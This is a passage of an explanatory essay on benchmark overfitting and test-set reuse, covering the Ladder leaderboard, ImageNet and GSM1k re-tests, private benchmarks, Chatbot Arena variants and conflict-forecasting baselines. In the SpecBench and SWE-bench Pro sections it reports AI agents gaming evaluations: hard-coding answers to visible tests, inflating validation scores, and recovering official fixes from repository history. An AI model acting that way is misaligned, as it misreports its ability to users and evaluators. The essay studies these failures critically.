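With a margin of 1 point, models that score 70.2, 70.7, 71.4, 71.2 and 72.8 would produce the published scores 70, 70, 71, 71 and 73. The entrant never learns that the second model did better than the first. Each new record must beat the last by at least a point, so there can be only about a hundred records, and entrants learn little about the test questions from the published scores. Blum and Hardt prove that whatever strategy the entrants use, the error in the best published score is at most of the order of $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. On an ordinary leaderboard, the random-answer attack produces an error that grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$, so a hundred times as many submissions make the error ten times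 as large.

They also tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, using 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Its ranking was nearly the same as Kaggle's. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result shows that the Ladder does very little harm to an honest contest, but not that this contest needed it.

An entrant with several accounts can combine the feedback from each. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Both methods also work only if someone controls the release of every score. If the questions are public, as they are for most of the benchmarks in evaluation reports, a developer can run the test on its own computers as often as it likes.

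### Why reuse did less harm than feared

By the late 2010s, researchers had been testing image classifiers on the same two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet has larger photographs in many more. Researchers often tuned their models directly on the test images, so they had good theoretical reason to expect overfitting.

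In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets to check whether repeated attempts on the original ones had led to overfitting. They took images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. The original CIFAR-10 team had paid students to label images, and two graduate students on the new team did this for the new CIFAR-10 test set.

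Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. For each model, Recht and colleagues split the change in error from the old test set to the new one into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

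$L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are the model's error rates on the old and new test sets, and $L_{\mathcal{D}}$ and $L_{\mathcal{D}'}$ are its error rates on the populations behind them. The adaptivity gap is the difference between $L_S$ and $L_{\mathcal{D}}$ caused by reusing the old test set. The distribution gap is the difference between $L_{\mathcal{D}}$ and $L_{\mathcal{D}'}$, which arises if the new images are harder. Sampling error was about 1 percentage point, too small to matter.

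Nobody can separate the first two gaps for a single model, but they predict different patterns across many models. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images. If that tuning had produced their gains, the gains should have shrunk on new images. Instead they grew:

| Model | Original test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: AlexNet, an early neural network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
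| ImageNet: best model on the original test | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10: random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10: best model on the original test | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |

Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images they had collected, they got almost exactly the original ImageNet accuracies.

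The trend could not reveal an adaptivity gap of the same size for every model, but it is strong evidence against the fear that years of progress had been an illusion. Claims that one classifier was better than another usually held up, while a claim that a classifier was 83 per cent accurate at recognising such photographs was wrong by 11 points on a careful copy of the test.

Kaggle's contests gave a more direct comparison. Kaggle shows teams their scores on one part of its hidden test cases during the contest and uses the other part for the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared scores on the two parts in about a hundred contests. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, as *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says the finding was deeply surprising because thousands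 of teams may compete on the same public scores.

Part of the explanation is that models resemble one another. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers tend to be right and wrong on the same pictures. Their scores therefore rise and fall together, like those of the correlated variants above, so a hundred similar models offer far fewer chances for a lucky high score than a hundred independent ones. Blum and Hardt suggest another reason, which is that researchers who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old record are in effect following the Ladder.

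The size of the original ImageNet test probably helped too. It had more than 10,000 images, whereas some widely cited tests of language models have a few hundred questions.

### Tests with language models

Recent experiments mostly agree that ordinary reuse does modest harm. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on two image tasks and three language tasks, choosing the settings either on a validation set or on the test set itself. Choosing on the test set raised scores on all five tasks, but often by less than other sources of chance, such as how the data were split. When they tuned every model on the test set, the ranking barely changed. But comparing models tuned on the test set with models tuned on a validation set was unfair, and readers of an evaluation report usually can't tell which kind of comparison it makes.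 The language models were also small, with at most 142 million weights.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) studied AI agents that do machine-learning research. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus trained a series of models, using validation-set scores to decide what to try next. A second agent summarised the winning approach in as few as 32 tokens, and a third, which had never seen the validation set, built a model from that summary. The new model largely matched the first agent's model on tasks ranging from image classification to language modelling. Since 32 tokens can't hold many facts about particular validation cases, most of the gains must have come from approaches that work in general.

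Bertran and colleagues also ran the agents with a version of the Ladder that reveals only whether a model has beaten the previous best. The agents did at least as well as with full scores. With 5,000 validation cases, 50 attempts and seven improvements, the guaranteed margin for the final model is 4.7 points.

Then they gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score above all else. At 38 of the 102 points where an agent reported progress, its validation result was more than 10 per cent better than its result on held-out data. These gains disappeared when another agent tried to reproduce them from a short summary. So the reassuring results hold only when agents are trying to build a good model rather than maximise the score.

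The Ladder works because a single ranking can have only a limited number of new records. Language-model benchmarks often publish a separate score for each task, and a model that sets no overall record may still be the best for someone who cares most about coding. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that publishing separate scores can remove the Ladder's protection. For a fixed number of tasks, the test size needed in the worst case grows with $\log k$. Once the number of tasks is a large enough multiple of $\log k$, the test size needed in the worst case grows with $\sqrt{k}$, as it would without the Ladder.

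They demonstrated the problem with a version of the random-answer attack. Each submission was a random rule for sending every question to one of two existing language models, and the final submission combined the most successful rules by majority vote. They made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the other benchmarks. The table gives the share of trials in which the final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones:

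| Benchmark | Scores shown by task | Overall records only |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% |

The final entry never ranked first on the held-out questions. Requiring each new record to beat the previous one by a margin helped much more when only overall scores were visible. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a point cut false wins to 8.4 per cent when only overall scores were visible, but only to 66.8 per cent when scores by task were visible.

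This was a deliberate attack with thousands of pointless submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same problem. Their result mainly weakens the argument that because image benchmarks with one main score have held up well, a benchmark with ten scores will hold up as well.

Even without adaptive reuse, the top entry on a leaderboard ranks first partly by chance. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the role of chance on SWE-bench Verified, the 500-problem coding benchmark that OpenAI later abandoned. Two of the 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2 per cent.

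Xu and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate how much luck added to the leaders' score. For each of 5,000 samples, they drew 268 of the 500 problems, ranked all the entries on them, and recorded how much better the winner did than on the full benchmark. They averaged this excess and scaled it down to match a test of 500 problems, which gave an estimate of 0.9 points. The method keeps each problem's results together across entries, so it accounts for entries that fail on the same problems.

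The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of these rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Some of those seven may still be real improvements, because the record that each new leader beat was probably inflated too. But the order at the top is uncertain. Xu and colleagues place 13 entries in a leading group that the benchmark can't reliably separate. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the leading group contained more than one model on 12 of them.

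These corrections account only for luck in the choice of problems, not for memorised solutions or faulty tests, both of which OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Keeping the questions secret does not remove that luck.

### Private variants in Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type whatever they like, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, so there is no fixed set of questions that could become less informative with repeated use. The site turns the votes into ratings on a scale like the one used for chess players, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time. New votes arrive constantly, but a developer can still enter several variants of a model and publish the best.

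For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled these contests between January and March 2025 and looked for unreleased models. They found 27 from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from university laboratories. The Arena published a rating only for the version that a company released.

To see how much a second attempt could help, the team entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The team disclosed that many of its members worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

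LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of the study in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the two copies' ratings were within each other's margins of error. It also said that its rules, published in March 2024, let any company test variants before release if capacity allowed.

The main disagreement was about how much private testing can raise a rating. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but report it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objected that the size of the effect depended on a spread of ratings that Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

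In the experiment with identical copies, each rating had a 95 per cent margin of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. As a rough estimate, the best of 27 equally good variants would then be rated 21 points too high on average. That is well below the simulated gains, but more than the difference between the two copies, which was enough to pass four competitors.

LMArena's strongest reply is that voting continues after a model's release, so a lucky start fades. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's rating as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. This would deal with luck, but not with variants that really do please the Arena's visitors more without being better at anything else. Singh and colleagues found a sign of this kind of fitting when they trained a model on varying amounts of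 Arena data. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, while its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

In an earlier, shorter response, the Arena had stressed that it publishes only the released model's score. The programmer Simon Willison saw that policy as the problem, because it lets a company test dozens of models and hide all but the best. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of variants, for example to three per company.

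### One history of war

Political scientists have this problem too, even when each team holds back its own data, because everyone who studies civil war relies on roughly the same record of the same wars. One team's held-out years are often another team's training data. Beck and colleagues tested their neural network on the disputes of 1986–89, which it had not been trained on. Their critics built a better logit after reading the results, and the two sides then argued over the same data.

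Cranmer and Desmarais warn that trying several models on a test set already exploits it, and that later studies should enlarge or replace the test set. Otherwise, a field can gradually come to favour models with more variables than the real process has.

Conflict researchers can follow this advice only slowly, because they have to wait for new wars. The test of Fearon and Laitin's model on 2000–2009 had 33 new onsets, or about three a year. Hindsight is also a problem, since someone who designs a model of war today has read about the 1990s, even if the model was not fitted to data from those years. AI evaluators are better off because they can usually write new questions.

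AI developers use up their tests much faster than political scientists do. SWE-bench Verified had 13 new records in 2025, and automated agents can make dozens of attempts without a researcher's involvement. AI companies also have more reason to keep trying until they get a lucky result, because it may win them customers and investment, while a political scientist may get an article out of one.

Undisclosed attempts are a problem in both fields, since a journal article rarely lists every regression its authors ran. A reader needs the number of attempts to calculate even the simple bound for models fixed in advance. To judge more complicated cases, the reader also needs to know how each attempt influenced the next. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants because the Arena showed them to the public under false names. Outsiders can't count the attempts a developer makes when it runs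 a benchmark on its own computers.

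## Newly written and private test questions

A developer cannot have practised on questions that did not exist when it built its model. After a benchmark is published, some evaluators therefore create a new held-out test by writing new questions, and compare the new scores with the old ones. Others alter the published tasks, add checks hidden from the model, or keep the questions private from the start. Comparing scores on new and old questions usually requires assuming that both sets are equally hard.

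### A second set of school arithmetic

GSM8K, the arithmetic benchmark that ERNIE could largely recite, dates from 2021. By June 2024 the best models scored above 95 per cent on it, and many researchers suspected that this was partly due to memorization. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested this with GSM1k, a matching benchmark of 1,205 new problems. They worked at Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers.

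Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and, without help from a language model, wrote new ones that took about as many steps to solve. Another person then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. After a further audit, 1,375 of the 2,108 problems remained. Their answers tended to be slightly larger than GSM8K's, which can make a problem harder for a language model, so the team dropped another 170 problems to make the answers in the two sets similar in size.

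Three checks suggested that GSM1k matched GSM8K. People who tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.1 problems in 15 minutes on GSM8K and 4.4 on GSM1k. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, language models whose training data predated GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

Among 2024 models, accuracy was up to 8 points lower on the new problems in GSM1k. Microsoft's Phi models and most models from the French company Mistral did worse on the new set at nearly every size. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored about the same on both sets, and some of Anthropic's Claude models did slightly better on the new one.

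### Telling overfitting from harder questions

For a model $m$, the fall in score from the old questions to the new ones has two parts, apart from chance:

$$D_m = d_m + o_m$$

Here $d_m$ is the drop that would occur without any exposure to the old questions, because the new ones are harder, and $o_m$ is the amount that exposure added to the old score. Evaluators can calculate only the sum of $d_m$ and $o_m$ from the two scores. But a model older than the benchmark has had no exposure, so its whole drop is $d_m$, and evaluators can subtract this from a newer model's drop.

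They can also compare models of similar ability. Several Claude models lost nothing on GSM1k, so harder questions are a poor explanation for the 6 points that Phi-2 lost. Small drops can also occur by chance. For a model that scores about 80 per cent, the difference between its scores on the two sets has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 3 points, so a small drop in a single model means little. The pattern across the whole Phi family is more convincing.

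Both comparisons assume that the new questions are harder by the same amount for every model. This is plausible for models with similar scores, but less plausible for GPT-2, which could do so little arithmetic that it would also have scored close to zero on a much harder set.

A twin benchmark measures the effect of exposure but doesn't show how the exposure happened. Zhang and colleagues found that models whose scores dropped more tended to assign a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, as they would if they had partly memorised it. But one of the most overfitted models, a version of Mistral trained by reinforcement learning to do mathematics, assigned the text a fairly low probability. The team suggests that the reward system used in training may have passed on information about the solutions. Developers may also have collected similar problems for training, or kept whichever version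 of a model scored best on GSM8K.

A model may show no drop even if its training data contained test questions. The Llemma models' published training data included a few GSM8K problems, yet the models showed hardly any overfitting. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company kept the test out of that model's data alone. They think it more likely that a strong model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. A model that would score 95 per cent without any leaked answers can gain at most 5 percentage points from them.

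Even the overfitted models could do arithmetic. Phi-2 solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size. The new results supported the claim that it could solve school arithmetic problems, although its old score had overstated how well.

### A twin for questions about myths

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common false beliefs. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) wrote a new set of questions to match part of its section on misconceptions. They call the new set a retro-holdout because they wanted questions that could have been a held-out part of the original dataset. For each new question, they picked an old one at random and imitated its topic, grammar and answer options. They also tried to reproduce the original dataset's bias towards Western subjects and its typical mistakes.

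They accepted the new set only when four tests failed to tell it apart from the old one at the 5 per cent level:

| Test | Result | Expected if the sets match |
|---|---|---|
| Three models older than TruthfulQA answer both sets | Scores differ by 1.2 to 3.3 points | No difference |
| A small language model learns to sort questions into old and new | 53.7% correct | 50% |
| People pick the new question out of three | 31.3% correct | 33.3% |
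| A program compares how similar the questions are in meaning | p-value of 6.7% | Above 5% |

Twenty models then answered both sets, and some scored up to 16 points lower on the new questions. GPT-3.5 lost 13.1 points, GPT-4 lost 11.1 and Mistral 7B lost 8.5. So overfitting seemed to affect leading models too, which the GSM1k results had not shown.

Haimes and colleagues conclude that any statistically significant gap must come from exposure to the benchmark, but their tests are not strong enough to support this. The comparisons for two of the three older models had margins of error of 7 and 8 points, so there could still be a real difference in difficulty. Haimes and colleagues also recommend revising the questions repeatedly until all four tests pass. This is a form of test-set reuse, so a pass is weaker evidence than it would be on a first attempt.

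The older models may also have been too weak for their scores to show a difference. Haimes and colleagues compare them to a primary-school pupil who takes two mathematics exams, one covering the whole school curriculum and the other mixing school and university questions. The pupil may get the same score on both because they can answer only the easy questions. Something similar could have happened with the myths. TruthfulQA's writers probably used up many of the best-known ones, so the twin may rely on myths that fewer websites debunk. A weak model would get both kinds wrong, while a strong one would have learned the truth about the famous myths and do worse on the obscure ones, even if TruthfulQA was not in its training data.

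Asking people to answer both sets would help test this explanation. Zhang and colleagues did this for arithmetic, but participants in the TruthfulQA study only tried to tell the sets apart.

Haimes and colleagues also ran their tests on the 50 GSM1k problems that Scale had published, and could distinguish them from GSM8K problems. This suggests that benchmarks are hard to copy. But a program can learn to recognise differences in wording that don't affect difficulty, so the result does little to show that a difference in difficulty caused the gaps on GSM1k.

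Twins also go out of date. Parts of the retro-holdout appeared online in 2024, so it is reliable only for models whose training data end before then. Scale committed to releasing GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, expecting that school arithmetic would by then be too easy to distinguish between models. Both sets of results describe the models of 2024 and don't show how much current models' scores are inflated.

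### Small changes to familiar tasks

Altering an existing task takes less work than writing a new one. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo did this in MaxxBench, a research article published at Unlap on 20 October 2026. They changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, then updated the official solutions and tests to match. A change could be as small as requiring lowercase filenames. Many agents scored much lower on the altered tasks.

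This was surprising because the company Datacurve had designed DeepSWE to resist leakage. In *DeepSWE*, a talk on Datacurve's behalf, Shi (2026) explains that programmers familiar with each software project wrote the 113 tasks from scratch instead of reusing old repairs. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the solutions never entered the projects' own code, and agents work without internet access. But Datacurve also published the tasks and reference solutions. Writing tasks from scratch keeps them out of earlier models' training data, but once published, they could still enter the training data of later models.

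Qin and colleagues repeated the MaxxBench comparison in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8 per cent on the original tasks to 62.5 per cent on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent. Each model had four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one. If the attempts are treated as independent, each drop has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either drop. Qin and colleagues take the drops as a sign that the models may be overfitted to the original tasks.

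The altered tasks could also be harder, because an extra requirement gives an agent another way to fail. If DeepSeek's model missed a new requirement in 17.5 per cent of otherwise successful attempts, its score would fall from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent without any overfitting. A rate of 18.9 per cent would account for Kimi's drop. Such omissions are common. Shi reports that in the trials Datacurve examined, Claude models left out part of a multi-part request about two times in three.

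Comparing the two models doesn't help separate the explanations, because the difference between their drops is only 2.5 points, well within the margin of error. The models could be overfitted to about the same degree, or not at all. Exposure is more plausible for Kimi-K3.1-Pro because it had cited hidden rules from Terminal-Bench, but that doesn't show how much exposure contributed to this drop.

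A model whose training ended just before DeepSWE's release would make a good comparison. Because DeepSWE appeared in 2026, that model would be far closer in ability to the tested models than GPT-2 was to the models of 2024. If it also lost 13 points, that would suggest the altered tasks are harder, whereas a loss of 2 points would make overfitting the better explanation. Programmers who had never seen either version could also attempt both, as people did with arithmetic in Scale's study.

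Whatever the cause, the altered score matters to anyone who wants to use the agent. A company that needs lowercase filenames gains little from an agent that succeeds only on the familiar form of the task.

### Tests that the agent cannot see

An agent can also overfit during a single task. Programmers often give a coding agent a set of tests, and the agent keeps revising its program until the tests pass. The resulting code may work for those tests and little else. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 30 tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format to an operating-system kernel.

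Each task comes with a written specification and about 60 visible tests on average, each covering a single feature. After the agent has finished, the evaluators run about 90 hidden tests that combine those features. If the task is to build a database, for example, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables and that it can group records. A hidden test would require both in the same query. The specification already demands such combinations, and an official solution passes all the tests. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

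$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

Nearly all agents passed almost all of the visible tests. Anthropic's Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 points across three ways of organising its attempts. Gaps were larger for longer programs. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose official solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks whose solution had more than 25,000. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap. In one run, the agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

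Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which means earning the reward without doing what the user wanted. The term fits the memorising compiler, but a program written in good faith can also show a gap. Suppose each of its features handles 95 per cent of the situations that the visible tests leave out, and failures are independent. The program would then pass 86 per cent of hidden tests that combine three features and 60 per cent of those that combine ten. Zhao and colleagues also found smaller gaps for more capable models, as one would expect if the problem were partly a lack of skill at fitting a large program together.

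Another set of hidden tests, each checking a single feature on new inputs, could distinguish a program that had memorised the visible answers from one whose features worked separately but not together. The first would fail these tests, while the second would pass them and fail only the tests that combine features.

Evaluators can also write stricter tests after the agents have submitted their work. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified, using a language model to write tests for code that the original tests never ran and for deliberately faulty repairs that the original tests had accepted. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 repairs that had counted as correct, or about 20 per cent. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, moving it from first place to fifth.

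One of the original tests checked that a program handled database passwords, but it used only passwords already stored as text. Twenty-five faulty repairs therefore passed even though they omitted a conversion that other passwords needed. OpenAI had found the opposite fault in the same benchmark, where some tests rejected correct repairs. A benchmark can have both faults, and some of the new tests may also be too strict. But the agents had finished before the new tests existed, so the drop comes from errors in the repairs or in the new tests, not from leakage.

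### Who holds the private questions

A private test set avoids the need for a twin, as long as it stays private. Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, combines private datasets with public ones on its leaderboards for this reason. But readers then have to trust whoever holds the questions. Three well-known benchmarks divide that trust differently:

| | FrontierMath | ARC-AGI | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
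| Content | Advanced mathematics | Puzzles with coloured grids | Changes to real software |
| Who holds the private part | Epoch AI, with OpenAI holding most of it too | The ARC Prize Foundation | Scale AI |
| Who else may have seen it | Problem writers and reviewers | Developers whose models have answered the semi-private tasks | Companies that supplied private code |
| What outsiders cannot verify | Whether OpenAI's access influenced its models | Whether developers kept the tasks they received | Whether the private tasks are sound |

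Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a collection of unpublished problems by professional mathematicians. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. The FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support only in a revised version released after that announcement. In January 2025 Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known this.

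Epoch AI replied that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's announcement, and admitted it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. It also planned a held-out set whose solutions OpenAI would not have. That set came to about 50 problems.

A promise not to train on the problems does not make them a held-out test, because the developer can still use scores on them to choose between versions of a model. The held-out set of 50 problems helps, but it is small. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, the difference between its scores on those 50 and on the 240 others has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so a moderate advantage from access could go undetected.

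The public version of o3 solved about 10 per cent of the problems when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model with more computing power, and Epoch AI used a different selection of problems, so the result did not show that OpenAI had trained on them. The dispute remained unresolved because outsiders could not see the training data or repeat the original test.

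ARC-AGI has public, semi-private and fully private tasks. Anyone can practise on the public ones. The ARC Prize Foundation tests commercial models on the second set, which it calls semi-private because it has to send the tasks to the developers' computers. It reserves the fully private tasks for contest entries, which run without an internet connection. Running offline keeps the tasks secret, but entrants can still use their scores to adjust later entries. By the end of 2024, entrants had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. With that many scores, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, even if nobody had used an earlier score to improve a later entry. The organisers introduced new tasks in 2025.

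Sending a question to a commercial model reveals the question to the developer, but not the official answer. The developer could store the question and have someone solve it later. Zhang and colleagues took this risk with GSM1k because they believed that companies did not usually train on such queries, but they kept back a few finished problems in case they were wrong. If a model later did well on GSM1k but badly on the unused problems, this would raise suspicion that it had been trained on GSM1k, although so few problems could reveal only a large difference.

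SWE-bench Pro has a public part, a held-out part drawn from other open-source projects, and a commercial part based on companies' private code. The held-out part is not entirely secret, because the projects' history is public and may contain the repairs. The test environment can also reveal them. Shi reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover the official repair from a project's stored history in 25 per cent of the runs Datacurve examined, and Opus 4.7 in 18 per cent. Gemini models did so in about 1 per cent of runs, and GPT models never did. These figures include attempts that failed, and Datacurve sells training data and promotes a rival benchmark. DeepSWE now prevents this kind of recovery by deleting the later history.

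Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because it could inspect them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a later version in which hired engineers reviewed and repaired the tasks. It also describes countermeasures against exploits the team had observed. Outsiders cannot audit tasks they are not allowed to see. An independent auditor with access to the private questions could check them without publishing them, but each extra reader makes a leak more likely.

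### Questions chosen because a model failed

New and private questions can still give a misleading score if their writers chose them for the wrong reason. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, collected 544 prompts that are easy for people. They chose starting questions for their simplicity, relatability and "Shock Value", meaning that a leading model's failure would be surprising. They then built each one into a family of four related prompts. About 20 per cent of the prompts are public.

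The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. The result supports the claim that strong models still fail unpredictably on some easy tasks. However, the prompts were not a random sample of the easy questions people normally ask, so the result does not show that the models fail 2 to 4 per cent of those questions.

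A test built only from one model's failures would be even less representative. Suppose models A and B each answer 95 per cent of 10,000 easy questions correctly, and 200 of their 500 errors are on the same questions. On a test built from the 500 questions that A got wrong, B will score 60 per cent, and A will score zero if it repeats its errors. Both scores are far below 95 per cent, and B appears much better than A even though they are equally accurate on the full set. If some of A's errors were due to chance, its score will rise on a second attempt even if the model hasn't improved.

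If Kelly and colleagues chose some of their starting questions because a model had failed them, the related prompts may soften this effect, since that model won't necessarily fail the other three. They found that visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers. This share depends on how many visual prompts they included, so it does not measure the share of everyday errors that involve images.

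TruthfulQA shows that the effect can persist. Its writers tested their first questions on a version of GPT-3 and discarded many that it answered correctly. They then wrote more questions without this filter. Haimes and colleagues found that other GPT-3 models did significantly better on the unfiltered questions. They could not create a matching new set for the filtered questions because the model used for filtering was no longer available.

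Evaluators can keep the difficult questions and still estimate ordinary performance if they record how they found them. They would need to draw the candidate questions at random from the tasks they care about, and keep a random sample of the ones that the model answered correctly. Suppose a model failed 500 of 10,000 candidates. If a newer model answers 60 per cent of those 500 correctly, and 98 per cent of a sample from the other 9,500, its estimated accuracy on the whole collection is

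$$0.05 \times 60\% + 0.95 \times 98\% = 96.1\%$$

A test built only from the failures would have reported 60 per cent.

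## Whether a score predicts later results better than a simple baseline

A benchmark score helps with prediction only if it predicts later results better than a simple guess would. If a developer's last model solved 70 per cent of some kind of task, most people would expect the next one to solve about 70 per cent or slightly more. Even if the next model scores as well on new questions as it did on the benchmark, its benchmark score can still predict no better than that guess.

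Conflict forecasters have the same problem because wars recur in the same places. ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, credits the early-warning system VIEWS with a strong track record, reporting that it correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. Many countries stay on that list from one year to the next, so these counts show little about VIEWS's skill until someone compares them with how many countries the previous year's list would have got right.

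### Fixing a prediction before the outcome exists

Cranmer and Desmarais say that, for statistical purposes, whether the predicted events were in the training data matters much more than whether they have already happened. This is correct in principle, but the civil-war studies show that information about past outcomes often gets into a model anyway, through imputed values, reused files or the researcher's own knowledge of history.

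Publishing a forecast before the outcome occurs prevents all of these problems. Nobody can tune a model to a war that has not started, and a team that has published its forecast cannot quietly drop it when it fails. But researchers have to wait for results, and they get only as many test cases as there are new events. A team could still publish twenty forecasts and later advertise the best, so readers need to know how many it published.

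### Three criteria for a baseline

A forecast also needs something to beat. Cranmer and Desmarais object to the usual comparison, a null model in which none of the factors has any relationship with the outcome. Such a model is almost certainly false in politics, so beating it is no achievement. A better opponent would be the best model in the existing literature, but most articles don't report how well their models predict, and rebuilding someone else's model is often difficult. They therefore propose a baseline that researchers can construct for any outcome recorded over time, as the best model they can specify without using the theory under test. It has to meet three criteria:

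1. It uses only data on the outcome itself. A baseline for war uses the record of past wars and leaves out trade, democracy and everything else.
2. It makes all its predictions out-of-sample.
3. Researchers judge it with a measure of accuracy that suits the outcome. For rare events such as war, this means precision and recall in place of the ROC curve.

The first criterion makes baselines comparable between subjects, because the same method works for wars, elections or test scores. A baseline built from the outcome alone also leaves fewer choices to dispute. When Beck and colleagues argued with their critics over whether a neural network had beaten a logit, much of the disagreement was about which factors the logit should contain. An outcome-only baseline can still be complex, because the history of who fought whom contains a great deal of structure.

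### Past wars against theories of war

Cranmer and Desmarais tried this on conflicts between states. For each year from 1979 to 2001, they predicted which countries would start a conflict with which others, using conflicts from the preceding one, five or ten years. One set of models used only measures calculated from past conflicts. One such measure, "flow", multiplies the number of conflicts one country has started by the number in which the other has been the target. Another counts the third countries both have fought. A second set of models used outside variables from the literature, including joint democracy, trade, alliances, relative power and distance. A third set used both kinds of variables.

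They ran every set through the same four methods: a logit, an elastic net (a penalised regression), boosted decision trees and a neural network. This made the comparison fair, since beating a published regression not designed for prediction would prove little.

The best model was an elastic net that used only past conflicts, with a five-year window. Models with outside variables alone generally did worse, and adding outside variables to the record of past conflicts usually lowered accuracy. Cranmer and Desmarais take that drop in accuracy as a sign of overfitting. The elastic net regularly discarded trade, defensive alliances, relative power and joint democracy, which are long-standing explanations of war and peace.

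The winning model still performed poorly in absolute terms. Its area under the precision-recall curve was slightly over 0.07, compared with well under 0.01 for guessing. This area averages precision over all levels of recall, so it means that about 7 in 100 predicted conflicts occurred, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Cranmer and Desmarais misread it to mean that the model correctly predicted about 7 per cent of conflicts.

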